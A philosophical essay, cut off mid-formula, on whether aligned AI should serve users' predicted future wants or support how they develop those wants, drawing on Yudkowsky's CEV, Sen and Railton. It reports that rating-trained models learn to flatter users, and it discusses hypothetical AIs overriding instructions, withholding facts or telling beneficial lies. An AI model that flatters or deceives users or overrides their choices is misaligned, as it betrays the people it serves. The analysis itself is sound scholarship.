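# Should an aligned AI give people what they would eventually want, or support how they come to want it?

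## The question, with an example and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act on what people want or value. Most of its methods treat a person's current wants as given. In a common one, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge which of two answers is better, and developers train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. But people's wants change as they learn, think and grow older, and a system that knows someone well may be able to predict what she will come to want. It could act on those later wants at once, help her come to them herself, or keep to what she wants today. Philosophers, economists and doctors argued over versions of this choice long before it came up in AI.

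Suppose a woman who cannot read gets letters from her landlord, a clinic, her son's school and the housing office. She photographs them for an assistant on her phone and asks it to deal with them. She says it can discard anything from the housing office, because that office has only ever brought her trouble. This month the office is offering a rent rebate to tenants who apply by a deadline.

The assistant can do as she asks, which means answering the clinic and the school and dropping the offer. It can work out what she would want if she could read, and file the claim. Or it can use the letters to teach her to read. Teaching is slow. *The words that change lives* (United Nations Development Programme, 2026) describes a programme in three prisons in Benin that takes 250 to 300 hours over six months. By the end, she may want things that nobody, including her, foresaw.

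Many people are in her position. *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, from the UN's economic and social department, reports that 739 million adults and young people lacked basic literacy in 2024, two-thirds of them women. Axios' *AI is masking America's "post-literate" workforce* (2026) cites estimates that roughly 130 million adults in the United States read below a sixth-grade level. Workers among them have long relied on relatives and colleagues for help, and AI tools now provide some of it. *Can AI Bridge the Literacy Gap?* describes an assistant similar to the one in the example. It uses GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, to turn official documents into short plain text with action points for Dutch adults who read poorly. The designers invited six participants to their study, so it provides little evidence beyond the fact that people build such assistants.

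### End-states, paths, scaffolding and paternalism

An end-state preference is what a person would want after some process of learning, reflection or growth, as opposed to what they want now. The choice of process matters a great deal. "What she would want if she could read" might mean what she would want, as she is now, if she knew what the housing office had written, which is almost certainly the rebate. It might also mean what she would want after six months of reading lessons and any other changes those months brought. An assistant could be right about the rebate and still be very wrong about what she would want after the lessons. An end-state preference defined by improved conditions, such as full information, is called an idealized preference, whether or not the person ever reaches those conditions.

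A person's developmental path is the sequence of experiences, choices and acquired skills through which they come to their later preferences. A society can have one too. Bora Lwahisa, a trader in eastern Congo profiled by UNDP, could not always tell her business's capital from its earnings. After two months of classes, she has better control of the business and can write her own name, and she now wants to help her children with their homework. Her path includes the arithmetic and the other women in the class, some of whom walk dozens of kilometres to get there.

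Scaffolding is help fitted to what a learner can almost do alone, and withdrawn as she becomes able to do it. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, traces the word to a 1976 article by Wood, Bruner and Ross about a tutor helping children build a wooden puzzle. The tutor judges what the child can manage, supplies the rest, then judges again. With the letters, the assistant might mark the date and the sum owed, read the hard words aloud and leave her the ones she knows, then read fewer the next month. Pea treats this fading as essential, and calls help that never fades distributed intelligence. With that kind of help, the woman could read her letters with the phone but still not without it. Such help can still be valuable. Pea points out that people could not do many modern activities without computers, and nobody expects that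 support to fade.

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices, without her consent, for her own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* treats interference as the hardest of these conditions to define, but counts lying and withholding information that a person has a right to among the clear cases. An assistant is paternalistic if it files the claim against her instruction and never mentions the offer, or if it refuses to read her the clinic's letter until she has finished today's lesson. An assistant can therefore be paternalistic whether it acts on a prediction of what she will want or teaches her. Neither assistant would be paternalistic if she had agreed to what it did.

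### Three gaps between present and later wants

Her present and later wants can differ because she lacks facts, because she lacks a skill or an experience, or because her values change. Predicting her later wants works well when she is only missing facts, but badly when her values change.

In the rebate case she is missing facts, and learning about the offer doesn't change her wish to keep her money and stay out of trouble. In decision theory's terms, her utility function (a ranking of outcomes by how much she wants them) stays the same and only the probabilities change. So the assistant can use her present aims and the true contents of the envelope to work out what she would choose. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, calls this target informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if she were rational and informed. The assistant can check its prediction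 within a minute by reading her the letter and asking what she wants. Gabriel's reservation is that information doesn't correct bad ends, since someone can know every fact and still want to hurt herself or her neighbour.

Suppose she says that reading is no use to her at her age. She has never read anything, so she may be like someone who has never tasted durian, the strong-smelling fruit that the philosopher L. A. Paul uses as an example. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, that person cannot learn from other people's descriptions what durian tastes like or how she will value it. Opening a private letter and being the only one who knows what is in it may also be an experience she cannot judge from descriptions. An assistant with records of thousands of adult learners could still predict that she would come to prize it, and might well be right. But she cannot check that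 prediction as she checked the rebate, so she must either trust it or learn to read. When someone lacks a skill, the assistant can sometimes do the task for them, as software could have kept Lwahisa's accounts, though it could not have given her the experience of writing her own name.

Values are a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes learning what an experience is like from personal transformation, in which a person's core preferences and life goals change. Suppose the lessons take place in a tenants' hall. The woman used to want a quiet life most, but a year later she ranks standing up to her landlord above it. Her ranking changed without her discovering any fact about quiet lives that she had overlooked.

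Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that when people's preferences change through learning or reasoning, a system can aim at their informed preferences, and might even infer what they would come to want if they thought harder. But preferences also change by drift, by transformation, or by an act of will, as when someone practises an art to appreciate it better. The paper argues that in these cases the later preferences are in no sense more informed or more rational than the earlier ones.

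Prediction then runs into two problems. The first is accuracy, because the result may depend on who teaches her, who sits beside her and what she reads first. The second is that even a perfect forecast would not give the assistant a reason to put what she will want ahead of what she wants now. If the assistant knew for certain that in a year she would relish a fight with the landlord, and picked the fight today, it would be overriding her present wish for quiet for the sake of a desire she does not have yet. She may never have it if the fight goes badly and she loses the flat.

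Writers on paternalism draw a similar line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weak paternalist as someone who will interfere with mistakes about facts but not with mistakes about values. They would restrain a man who jumps out of a window because he believes he will float down, but not a man who jumps because he thinks spontaneity is important. A strong paternalist may restrain both.

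This doesn't mean that present wants should take priority by default. "No use to me at my age" may be an adaptive preference, one shaped by a lack of options. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people with few opportunities and little hope reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than people who grew up with more. But a woman who has thought about her remaining years and would rather spend them on something else might use the same words.

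Planners misjudge this too. BRAC, a Bangladeshi development organisation, launched an adult literacy campaign to raise poor people's awareness of their situation, when 80 percent of adults could not read or write. According to a first-hand account in The Daily Star, participants replied firmly that their priority was schooling for their children. They might still have been glad of the classes afterwards, but the episode shows how easily an outsider with a theory can mistake his hopes for people for what they would want themselves. Lwahisa's story suggests that some later wants are easy to guess, since it is hardly surprising that a mother who learns to read then wants to help with homework.

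The three gaps overlap. A person who finds that she enjoys something may start to value it for its own sake, so an experience can change her values. Some philosophers suspect that all apparent change in basic preferences comes from new information. If they are right, the problem of changed values reduces to predicting what she will learn, which is still hard but less strange.

Some changes are also just noise. If the woman says "bin it" on Monday and "keep it" on Tuesday, she may have been tired on Monday. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses how to train AI from people whose moral judgments shift over time. It argues that which judgments to follow depends on why they differ, and suggests reweighting the data where the change is legitimate and using noise-resistant training methods where the variation is random.

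### Three positions and where they part

Some people think the assistant should serve the end-state by acting now on its best estimate of what she would want after learning and reflection. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) is a proposal to do this for humanity as a whole. Others think the assistant should support the path by helping her develop and letting her decide what she ends up wanting. This view has roots in Sen's work on capability, meaning people's real freedom to do and be things. A third group thinks the assistant should serve her present wants by doing what she asks or now prefers, and change course when she changes her mind.

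Gabriel's list of six possible targets for alignment only partly fits this division. Instructions, expressed intentions and revealed preferences (the ones a person's behaviour shows) belong with present wants, and informed preferences belong with the end-state. The other two, a person's objective interests and moral values, are standards separate from what she wants at any time. None of the six is a process, though Gabriel counts education and autonomy among a person's interests, and someone who favours the path could start from there. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come closer to describing a process, with an ideal assistant that does not assume it knows a person's values for certain and lets those values grow through exploration and reflection, without manipulating her.

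The three positions often imply the same action. For example, reading her the housing office's offer and asking what she wants to do satisfies all three. They differ on four questions.

What she would eventually want may be path dependent, meaning that it depends on how she learns to read. If every decent way of learning would leave her wanting much the same things, the assistant has a target, and the only difficulty is finding it. But if a church class, a tenants' hall and a phone app would each leave her with different aims, there is no single answer to what she would eventually want. If the dependence is strong, giving people what they would eventually want looks much less attractive as a goal.

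Predicting what someone will eventually want can change what they come to want. If an assistant predicts that she will never want to read and therefore answers every letter for her, it takes away her main reason to learn and makes the prediction come true. Asking her what she wants can also affect her preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people partly build their preferences as they answer questions and make choices. People view a medical treatment more favorably when doctors describe it by survival rates than by the equivalent death rates. They also come to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Her preference about reading is probably both. Kanwal and Tran conclude that a system that interacts with people over time cannot avoid shaping what they want, and that designers should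 govern that influence. This is also a problem for serving people's present wants, because the assistant's earlier answers may have helped produce them.

Delivering a result early may reduce the value of some goods but not others. The rebate is worth the same whoever fills in the form. But an assistant could also write a woman's letter to her estranged sister, in words it predicts she would have found after a year of lessons. That letter seems to be worth less than one she wrote herself, and perhaps worth nothing if the sister finds out. John Stuart Mill held that a person's way of laying out his life is best "because it is his own mode". There is also a practical worry. Workers who use AI to get past their reading difficulties can produce answers they don't fully understand, according to Axios, and the weakness shows only when someone asks them for a judgment. Anyone who wants an AI to serve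 the end-state has to say which goods are like the rebate and which are like the letter.

Finally, what should the assistant do when no path is open? The eviction hearing may be on Thursday, or her sight may be failing, and lessons would not help in either case. Someone who favors supporting the path must then rely on her present wants or on a guess at her later ones. Dementia is harder still, because she will come to know less than she does now. Her later wants then have no claim to be wiser, and she will never become the better-informed version of herself whose wants the assistant might try to guess.

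## The case for acting on what people would eventually want

Arguments for acting on what people would eventually want usually start from how badly their present wants can serve them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible and would have an unhappy marriage. People can also lack a desire for something they would love. Someone who has never tasted pineapple, for example, may have no wish to try it. A helper who considers only present wants will help the woman marry and won't offer anyone the pineapple they would love.

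Businesses can profit from such errors. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, point to late-night video and passive scrolling. People choose these in the moment, on products built to capture attention, though they say they value well-being, autonomy and close relationships. Kazeev and Phan admit that researchers still dispute how much harm heavy use does. Their evidence on AI training is more relevant to alignment. People who rate a model's answers reward agreement more reliably than correction, so a developer who trains on those ratings tends to get a model that flatters users, although users say honesty is among the things they most value in an AI.

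### What a better-informed self would want

Philosophers have long tried to say which wants a helper should trust instead. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the name is misleading because the test needs no therapist. A person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at a suitable moment. Brandt excluded all other influences, including prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and even relaxation exercises, any of which could bring someone else's values into the result. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would not. Brandt thought that "rationally desired" could replace "good" in moral philosophy.

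The woman who told her assistant to discard anything from the housing office would probably drop that instruction once she had pictured the rebate. But some desires survive any amount of information. Sennett's examples are a compulsive eater who knows the danger and an alcoholic who has already lost his family, job and friends. Brandt accepted that deeply ingrained desires like these would count as rational under his test, so an AI that aimed to satisfy whatever desires passed it would keep giving the alcoholic drinks.

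In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines a person, A, and a counterpart, A+, who has the same character but complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings and no faults of reasoning. Railton holds that what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie can't tell from how he feels that he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

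Railton asks what A+ wants *for A* because the two need different things. A+ knows everything, so he presumably has no wish to learn more, but he might very much want A to be curious. Asking the question this way also seems to deal with the alcoholic. Even knowing all the facts, he may still crave the next glass and yet prefer that his ordinary self not want it.

In Railton's account, facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make the fluids good for him and explain why Lonnie-Plus would choose them. A doctor who knows about dehydration can work from those facts without simulating Lonnie-Plus, and so could an AI. Working out everything the fully informed A+ would want is much harder. Railton thinks we can often say how a person's wants would change if he learned one thing, and that a series of such small changes might lead to A+. But this works only if the order of the changes makes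 no difference, which he concedes is a big "if".

Mill, Sidgwick, Rawls and Harsanyi all held some version of this view, and *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that welfare economists may still rely on the version based on informed preferences. The view's best-known recent critic, the philosopher David Enoch, points out that it makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, a flat battery would not matter. Similarly, he argues, improving someone's desires makes sense only if desires detect a good that exists without them. But accepting that means giving up the theory's starting point, that a person's desires make things good for her.

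Sobel replies that the extra information has a simpler purpose: to give the person an accurate idea of what she would be getting. He compares it to a careful ice-cream tasting, in which the testers cleanse their palates between flavours and vary the order, with no favourite in mind. That seems a good answer to Enoch. But the taster in Sobel's example eats the ice cream, while an AI that acts on a forecast would act without the person having tried the options.

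These theories also describe only what is good for Lonnie, and it doesn't follow from them that anyone should take the milk out of his hand.

### Fred and the two boxes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what was then the Singularity Institute, turned the idea into a goal for a machine. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the helper knows the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A a "decision" and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

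Yudkowsky lists several possible ways to help Fred and doesn't rank them. The helper could advise him to ask for B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him B, destroy A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into A, or let him make his mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. These would have very different effects on Fred. He would learn something by looking inside the boxes, but if the helper moved the diamond, he would go away believing that he had guessed right.

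Extrapolation is easy in the diamond example because learning where the diamond was would hardly change Fred. Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what code this Fred would want a friendly AI to have. To answer, Fred would need years of education and answers to moral questions that he can't yet ask. The different people he could become would write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of those people as himself.

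Yudkowsky uses three measures for how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Someone may have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and no amount of analysis will improve on that figure. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At a short distance, he would agree as soon as someone explained it. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the answer looked obvious. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. The woman's rebate is a short-distance case, and what she would want after six months of lessons is probably a medium-distance one.

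Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to humanity as a whole. A powerful AI would work out what people would wish for if they were improved in the four ways listed in CEV's definition.

"Knew more" covers Fred and the diamond. "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. A man plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week's thought he would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. "Were more the people we wished we were" covers desires that people would rather not have. Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts others, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified at the plan, so his volition does not include the murder. "Had grown up farther together" means that the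 AI has to estimate how people would influence one another, including the social pressures that make them kinder, rather than extrapolate each person as if he had made his decisions alone in a padded cell.

Yudkowsky's clause about the people we wish we were strengthens the position. Fred already wants to change in this way, unlike the tenant who would come to enjoy a fight with her landlord, and that seems like a reason to act on his later values.

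The other clauses govern how the AI combines and revises the results. It should act where people's extrapolated wishes converge, and leave options open where they don't. The strength and clarity of those wishes count as well as the number of people who share them, so a strong and clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 percent. The AI should also use people's extrapolated wishes to decide which of their desires to count, and whether to rewrite or replace the procedure itself.

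### Why "stop" comes more easily than "do this"

Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our very distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. The extrapolated wishes of our distant selves should therefore carry more weight as reasons to prevent an action than as reasons to require one.

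His reason is that blocking one narrow set of futures leaves the rest available, while steering humanity into one narrow set rules out nearly everything else. So an AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. As spread, muddle and distance grow, its licence to bring things about should also shrink faster than its licence to prevent them. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

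The rule is attractive when applied to the letters. An assistant that predicted, with some uncertainty, that the woman would come to love reading would not enrol her in a class, but it might still warn her before she threw out her late mother's letters.

However, Yudkowsky partly withdrew the rule two days into writing the same essay. He decided that limits of this kind could make it too hard for people to agree on replacing the programmers' first design with a better one. He moved them to a list of features that humanity might choose later, and said the starting design might include them only if they did not cause that problem. Defenses of CEV that cite its caution about positive action therefore rely on a feature its author treated as optional.

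Yudkowsky also limits who may extrapolate another person's wishes. In ordinary life, he writes, people should not go beyond the point where their friend would readily agree, because they predict badly and are too inclined to meddle. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision. Yudkowsky exempts a superintelligence because, he argues, it would not share these weaknesses. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his later restatement of the proposal, adds that CEV is far too difficult a goal for the first advanced AI. The case for CEV therefore offers little support for a phone assistant that overrules its user.

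### Moral growth and emergencies

In 2004, Yudkowsky was arguing mainly against people who wanted to give an AI a short list of moral principles. Many people who lived with slavery thought it normal and harmless, and he expects our descendants to judge some common practice of today just as harshly as we judge slavery. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. An AI that faithfully served present values would preserve such errors, perhaps forever.

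Arbital illustrates the same problem with the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle. Telling it to adopt whatever people would believe in a thousand years would not have solved the problem, because the AI would influence those beliefs and people might by then have ruined their own minds. The Greeks needed a way to tell improvement from mere change. CEV treats changes as improvements when they come from learning facts, considering more arguments and understanding oneself better.

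Asking people to approve the result in advance would not solve the problem. Yudkowsky imagines showing the year 2000 to Americans of 1800. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have begun to doubt abolition. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a single tolerant person who would look at the outcome and approve or reject it, but he is uneasy about giving the past a veto over the future.

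Slavery was abolished because people argued, escaped, campaigned and fought, so anyone who wants an AI to support the developmental path can also claim abolition as an example. The case for acting early rests on the fact that enslaved people suffered while slaveholders and their governments slowly learned. If a system could have known in 1800 what almost everyone would later conclude, it is hard to see why it should have waited for the slaveholders to get there by themselves. The argument is much weaker when the same person does both the learning and the waiting, as the woman with the letters mostly does.

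Yudkowsky also argued from urgency. He thought that careless AI projects might well kill everyone, and he guessed that people would want CEV to provide "emergency first aid" to civilization and leave the rest of humanity's work to humanity. First aid doesn't require precise forecasts. An AI might be 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree to some measure, even if it couldn't predict what any one person would conclude. He reasoned that the more obvious the need is, the more likely people's extrapolated wishes are to converge.

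This is plausible, but it supports extrapolation less than it seems to. Hardly anyone today wants to be killed by a machine, so an AI that served only people's present wants would be permitted to give most of the same first aid.

### How much growing CEV leaves to people

Where the future depends on decisions that people have not yet made, Yudkowsky wants the AI to wait for those decisions. He would like it to set a few background rules that ordinary people can understand, and not to manage the details of their lives. CEV is therefore not a machine that computes humanity's final opinions and imposes them. In Arbital's example, an AI might find that nearly everyone wants protection from a machine that would turn them into paperclips, but that they have no common view about pizza toppings. It should then provide the protection and not interfere with the toppings.

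People also gain control as they mature. What someone decides today already counts toward their extrapolated volition, but a prediction that they would later be horrified by the decision can outweigh it. As people become wiser, their decisions and their volitions differ less often, until their direct vote can settle the matter. Yudkowsky thinks this handover follows from the definition and needs no special rule. It is uncomfortable, though, that the AI uses its own model to judge whether people are ready to do without it, since they count as mature when they decide what the AI predicts they would decide if they were wiser.

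Samantha Atkins, an early reader, objected that even a successful CEV would be a solution from outside humanity, an "alien 'gift'" that would fix what people could not. She asked why humanity should not improve itself and become able to handle its own problems. Yudkowsky first replied that the AI's programmers and donors are human and intend it to fix things, so at a very abstract level this is humanity solving its own problems. This reply is weak because it would apply equally to anything a few people did to everyone else. His better reply is that CEV need not be permanent. It would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", and people who die in the emergency will never have that chance.

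Atkins also suggested that a rare individual might already hold the vision that most people would reach once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky replied that the AI can recognise wisdom only through people's present judgments of it. It has to start with people as they are and work upward in steps, and the slightly wiser version at each step may revise what "wiser" means. On this point his theory is close to a theory of development, except that the AI carries out the development in a model, and the people themselves may never go through it.

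He also wants the AI to keep quiet about it. He fears that if it argued with people or showed its reasoning, they would consult it instead of working out their own philosophies. Silence would keep them from relying on the AI's reasoning, but it would also damage their independence, because people can't learn from a helper that never explains itself.

Others doubt that an end-state exists. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which treats CEV as a forerunner, does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. Its target is a changing collection of people who pursue many different goals.

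### The $250 gift

Yudkowsky returned to the question of growth in *Free to Optimize* (2009), an essay on how a much stronger being could help people without spoiling their lives. In its central example, an AI predicts that someone will earn $999,750 by their own efforts. Its goal is for them to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives them $250 and leaves. This raises the question of how much of the result the person achieved.

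On one view, the AI hardly interfered, because the person earned 99.975 percent of the money. On the rival view, what matters is what would have happened if the person had done nothing. The AI would have foreseen that and given them the whole million, so their work made no difference to the total. On this view, a flat gift of $1,000,000 that the person could earn on top of would interfere less, even though it is four thousand times as large as what the AI actually gave. The table gives the final amounts, including a case in which the AI aims at an exact total.

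| What the AI does | Person earns $999,750 | Person earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Tops the person up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Gives a flat $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |
| Ensures a total of exactly $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 |

A person who earns an extra dollar ends up a dollar richer only under the flat gift. The top-up has a problem that economists know from welfare policy, where a benefit that falls by a dollar for every dollar earned leaves recipients no financial reason to work.

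One objection is that the AI has already left, so if the person stops working now, they will have only $250. The essay's answer draws on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A player can take a box alone or take both the box and a smaller sum beside it. A very accurate predictor has put a million dollars in the box only if it predicted that the player would take the box alone. People who take only the box treat the prediction as depending on their decision. By the same reasoning, the $250 depends on the person's decision to work, because the AI would have given far more to someone it expected to be idle.

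One AI might give a hard-working person $1,000,000 without aiming at a total, while another gives the same person the same sum because it calculated that this would bring their total to exactly $1,999,750. On this account the calculated gift interferes more, so the person's freedom seems to depend on how the AI reasoned, which looks like a strange thing to care about. Readers who commented on the essay suggested a simpler approach, which is to ask what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less, and whether the results would have differed in proportion to the effort. That makes the complaint much less mysterious, and an auditor could in principle test for it.

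Yudkowsky also worries that people who believe help is certain will stop using their own strength. He cites children with hundred-million-dollar trust funds, though he accepts that not all of them suffer from it and offers no data. He rejects an AI that helps in secret, because people want to steer their lives, not merely believe that they do. His tentative solution is a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to learn and use. People would treat these rules as aeroplane designers treat gravity, learning how they work and building accordingly instead of praying for help.

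### Can the journey be part of the destination?

Yudkowsky's essay suggests a way to end the dispute. If people care about reaching a result by their own efforts, that is one more thing they want, and an AI that serves their end-state preferences will take it into account. It will cure cancer outright, because patients don't mind who finds the cure, but it will let the woman write to her estranged sister herself. Economists do something similar when they count the process that led to an outcome as part of the outcome, as Sen does with his "comprehensive outcomes".

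The suggestion refutes the crude objection that anyone who cares about end-states must always want to skip the process of reaching them. It also fits Railton's theory well, since the version of the woman who can already read may have no use for lessons and still want the version who can't read to have them.

But it runs into trouble when the AI is very capable. Suppose the system predicts that the woman will be happiest if she struggles somewhat with learning to read, gives up once and then succeeds in the fifth month, and it arranges exactly that. She goes through the whole process herself, but the AI has chosen every step. This is the same case as the bottom row of the table, with lessons in place of dollars. So the wish to steer one's own life can't just be one more thing for an AI to maximise. It has to limit how precisely the AI aims at any result, which is a large concession to those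 who favour supporting how people come to want things.

Under this suggestion, the AI also still decides by its forecast. If it predicts that she would not care about having learned by herself, it will skip the lessons. A defender of the path could accept that people value making up their own minds but deny that this is the only reason to let them. On that view, the assistant must follow her conclusion because she reached it, and a prediction that she would have reached it does not create the same obligation. The two approaches will agree as long as the forecasts are accurate and people want to do things for themselves. If a forecast is wrong, she has a chance to find out when she works through the question herself. And if what she ends up wanting depends on how she gets there, there may be no settled set of eventual wants to which the AI could add her wish to learn by herself.

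### Aspirations without extrapolation

Kazeev and Phan share Yudkowsky's distrust of present wants but drop most of the prediction of what people would eventually want. They propose training AI to meet fixed minimum standards that people endorse when they think about what AI they would like to deal with. The AI's objective is to solve the user's actual problem competently while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond these minimum standards, it can adapt to different cultures and values.

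Kazeev and Phan object that CEV is "volitional all the way down". Its only test of a right answer is what humanity would want, and nobody can apply that test without solving the entire extrapolation problem. By contrast, developers can check accuracy against the world today. Kazeev and Phan add that CEV's conditions of knowing more and thinking faster already presuppose accuracy and competence, so half of their floor makes explicit what CEV already assumes.

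The sharper disagreement is over lies told for a person's benefit. An AI that optimises for good outcomes will discover that patients are more likely to keep taking a treatment if it exaggerates its confidence in the treatment, and that exaggeration also gets people through marathon training. If a CEV system concluded that idealized humanity would approve of such lies, it would tell them. Kazeev and Phan forbid them whatever the benefit, and allow the AI only the choices about framing, emphasis and timing that an honest doctor could make. Their rule would forbid secretly moving Fred's diamond if that meant telling him he had guessed right. This seems an improvement on CEV because it protects people from a system that is confidently wrong about what they would eventually approve of.

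The floor is still justified partly by an end-state claim about what people aspire to on reflection. Kazeev and Phan also defend it on the grounds that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help with almost any goal, though they grant that an extrapolated humanity might not always insist on honesty or lawfulness. The floor also settles fewer questions than CEV was meant to. It requires the assistant to tell the woman about the rebate, but doesn't settle whether the assistant should then file the claim for her or teach her to read the form, because Kazeev and Phan judge competent help by the user's own goal, and the lessons might change her goals.

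## The case for supporting the way people get there

Whether an assistant should file the woman's claim or teach her to read depends partly on what counts as helping her. Economists usually judge how well someone is doing by what she owns or earns, or by how satisfied she is. The economist Amartya Sen has argued since the late 1970s that both measures miss what a person is really able to do and be, which he thinks is more important. If he is right, an assistant could satisfy every want the woman has or will ever have and still leave her badly off.

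### What people are free to do

*Freedom and the Foundations of Justice*, a chapter of Sen's book *Development as Freedom* (1999), begins with a parable about Annapurna, who can hire only one of three unemployed labourers who want the job of clearing her garden. Dinu is the poorest. Bishanno lost his money recently and is the most unhappy. Rogini has a chronic illness that the wages would let her cure, but she is less poor than Dinu, and she is fairly cheerful because she grew up learning that a young woman should not complain.

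If Annapurna looks only at income, she will hire Dinu, and if she looks only at happiness, she will hire Bishanno. She will see the case for Rogini only if she asks what the wages would enable each of them to do. Sen wants to show that whom Annapurna should hire depends on which facts she counts, and he doesn't insist that Rogini should get the job.

Income is a misleading measure of how well off people are because they can do different things with the same goods. Someone who can't move her legs can't use a bicycle to get around. If two tenants get the same letter about a rebate but only one can read it, only that tenant will claim the money. Satisfaction is also misleading, because people like Rogini get used to having little.

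Sen looks at functionings, the things a person actually does or is, and at capability, her real freedom to achieve them. He needs both because the options someone turns down can matter. A fasting person and a starving person may eat equally little, but the fasting person could have eaten. In the same way, a woman who can read but hands her letters to her son is better placed than a woman who has to hand them over because she can't read.

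Sen also separates well-being, which is how well a person's own life is going, from agency, which is her pursuit of whatever she values. That pursuit may do nothing for her well-being or even damage it. Someone who works for her country's independence may succeed and end up poor and exhausted. If the woman with the letters began spending her evenings helping neighbours fight evictions, her agency might grow while her health suffered. An AI that aimed only at her well-being would steer her away from that work, even if its forecasts were accurate.

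Sen declines to draw up a fixed list of the capabilities that matter and leaves the choice to public discussion, but Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who developed the approach alongside him, lists ten. They include bodily health, practical reason, affiliation, play and control over one's environment, and she argues that every society owes all its members a minimum level of each. She puts literacy under "senses, imagination and thought". She sees no need for Sen's separate notion of agency, because she thinks the difference between functioning and capability already covers it.

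Nussbaum also distinguishes internal capabilities, the abilities a person has developed, from combined capabilities, which are those abilities plus the circumstances to use them. A woman who can read but whose husband burns her books has only the internal capability. An app that reads text aloud does something like the reverse, since its user can find out what a letter says without being able to read.

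### The chair at the garden party

Sen thinks that people can value how a result comes about as well as the result itself. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) describes a guest who spots the most comfortable chair at a garden party. He would be delighted if the host led him to it, but he won't rush to take it himself, so he sits in a less comfortable one.

The guest looks inconsistent if we consider only who ends up in which chair, which Sen calls the culmination outcome, because he likes the soft chair best but does not choose it. The comprehensive outcome also includes how he came to sit there, and his preferences over these outcomes are consistent. He most prefers being offered the soft chair, then sitting in the hard chair, and then grabbing the soft chair.

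In this example, the guest gets the better chair only if somebody else chooses it for him, so it doesn't follow that people should do things for themselves. Similarly, some tenants would be too proud to apply for a rebate but glad to receive one without asking. How a result comes about can therefore be a reason for an assistant to act, as well as a reason to hold back.

Another example, from Sen's *The Idea of Justice* (2009), is closer to the problem of a predictive AI. Kim decides to spend Sunday at home. In one version, he does so freely. In another, thugs order him to stay indoors and threaten to punish him if he leaves. He stays home in both, but in the second he has lost the freedom to do anything else. Suppose an AI predicted with perfect accuracy that Kim would stay in, and locked the door. It would take away the same freedom the thugs did, and the accuracy of its prediction would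 not justify that.

Sen argues that the act of choosing also matters because people often have to choose before they have finished making up their minds. Someone who cannot rank two options can still choose sensibly, as long as nothing on offer is better than the one she takes. Sen calls such an option maximal, whereas an optimal option must be at least as good as every other. An AI looking for the best life for a person might therefore find that her values do not single one out.

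### A formal model of assistance

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn these ideas into a mathematical model of when AI help is permissible and when it does real good. It starts from one equation:

b = f(x; s, c)

Here x is the resources a person uses, such as money, information or a phone; s is the conditions of her society, including its libraries, buses and customs; and c is her own characteristics, such as her eyesight and whether she has learned to read. f is a way of using the resources, and b is the resulting bundle of functionings. If she has a library book (x), a bus to the library (s), and good eyes and the skill of reading (c), she can use the book for reading (f) and spend an afternoon with a novel (b).

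She usually has several resources and several ways to use them. Her freedom, Q, is the set of all the bundles she could reach:

Q = { b : b = f(x; s, c) for some f and x available to her }

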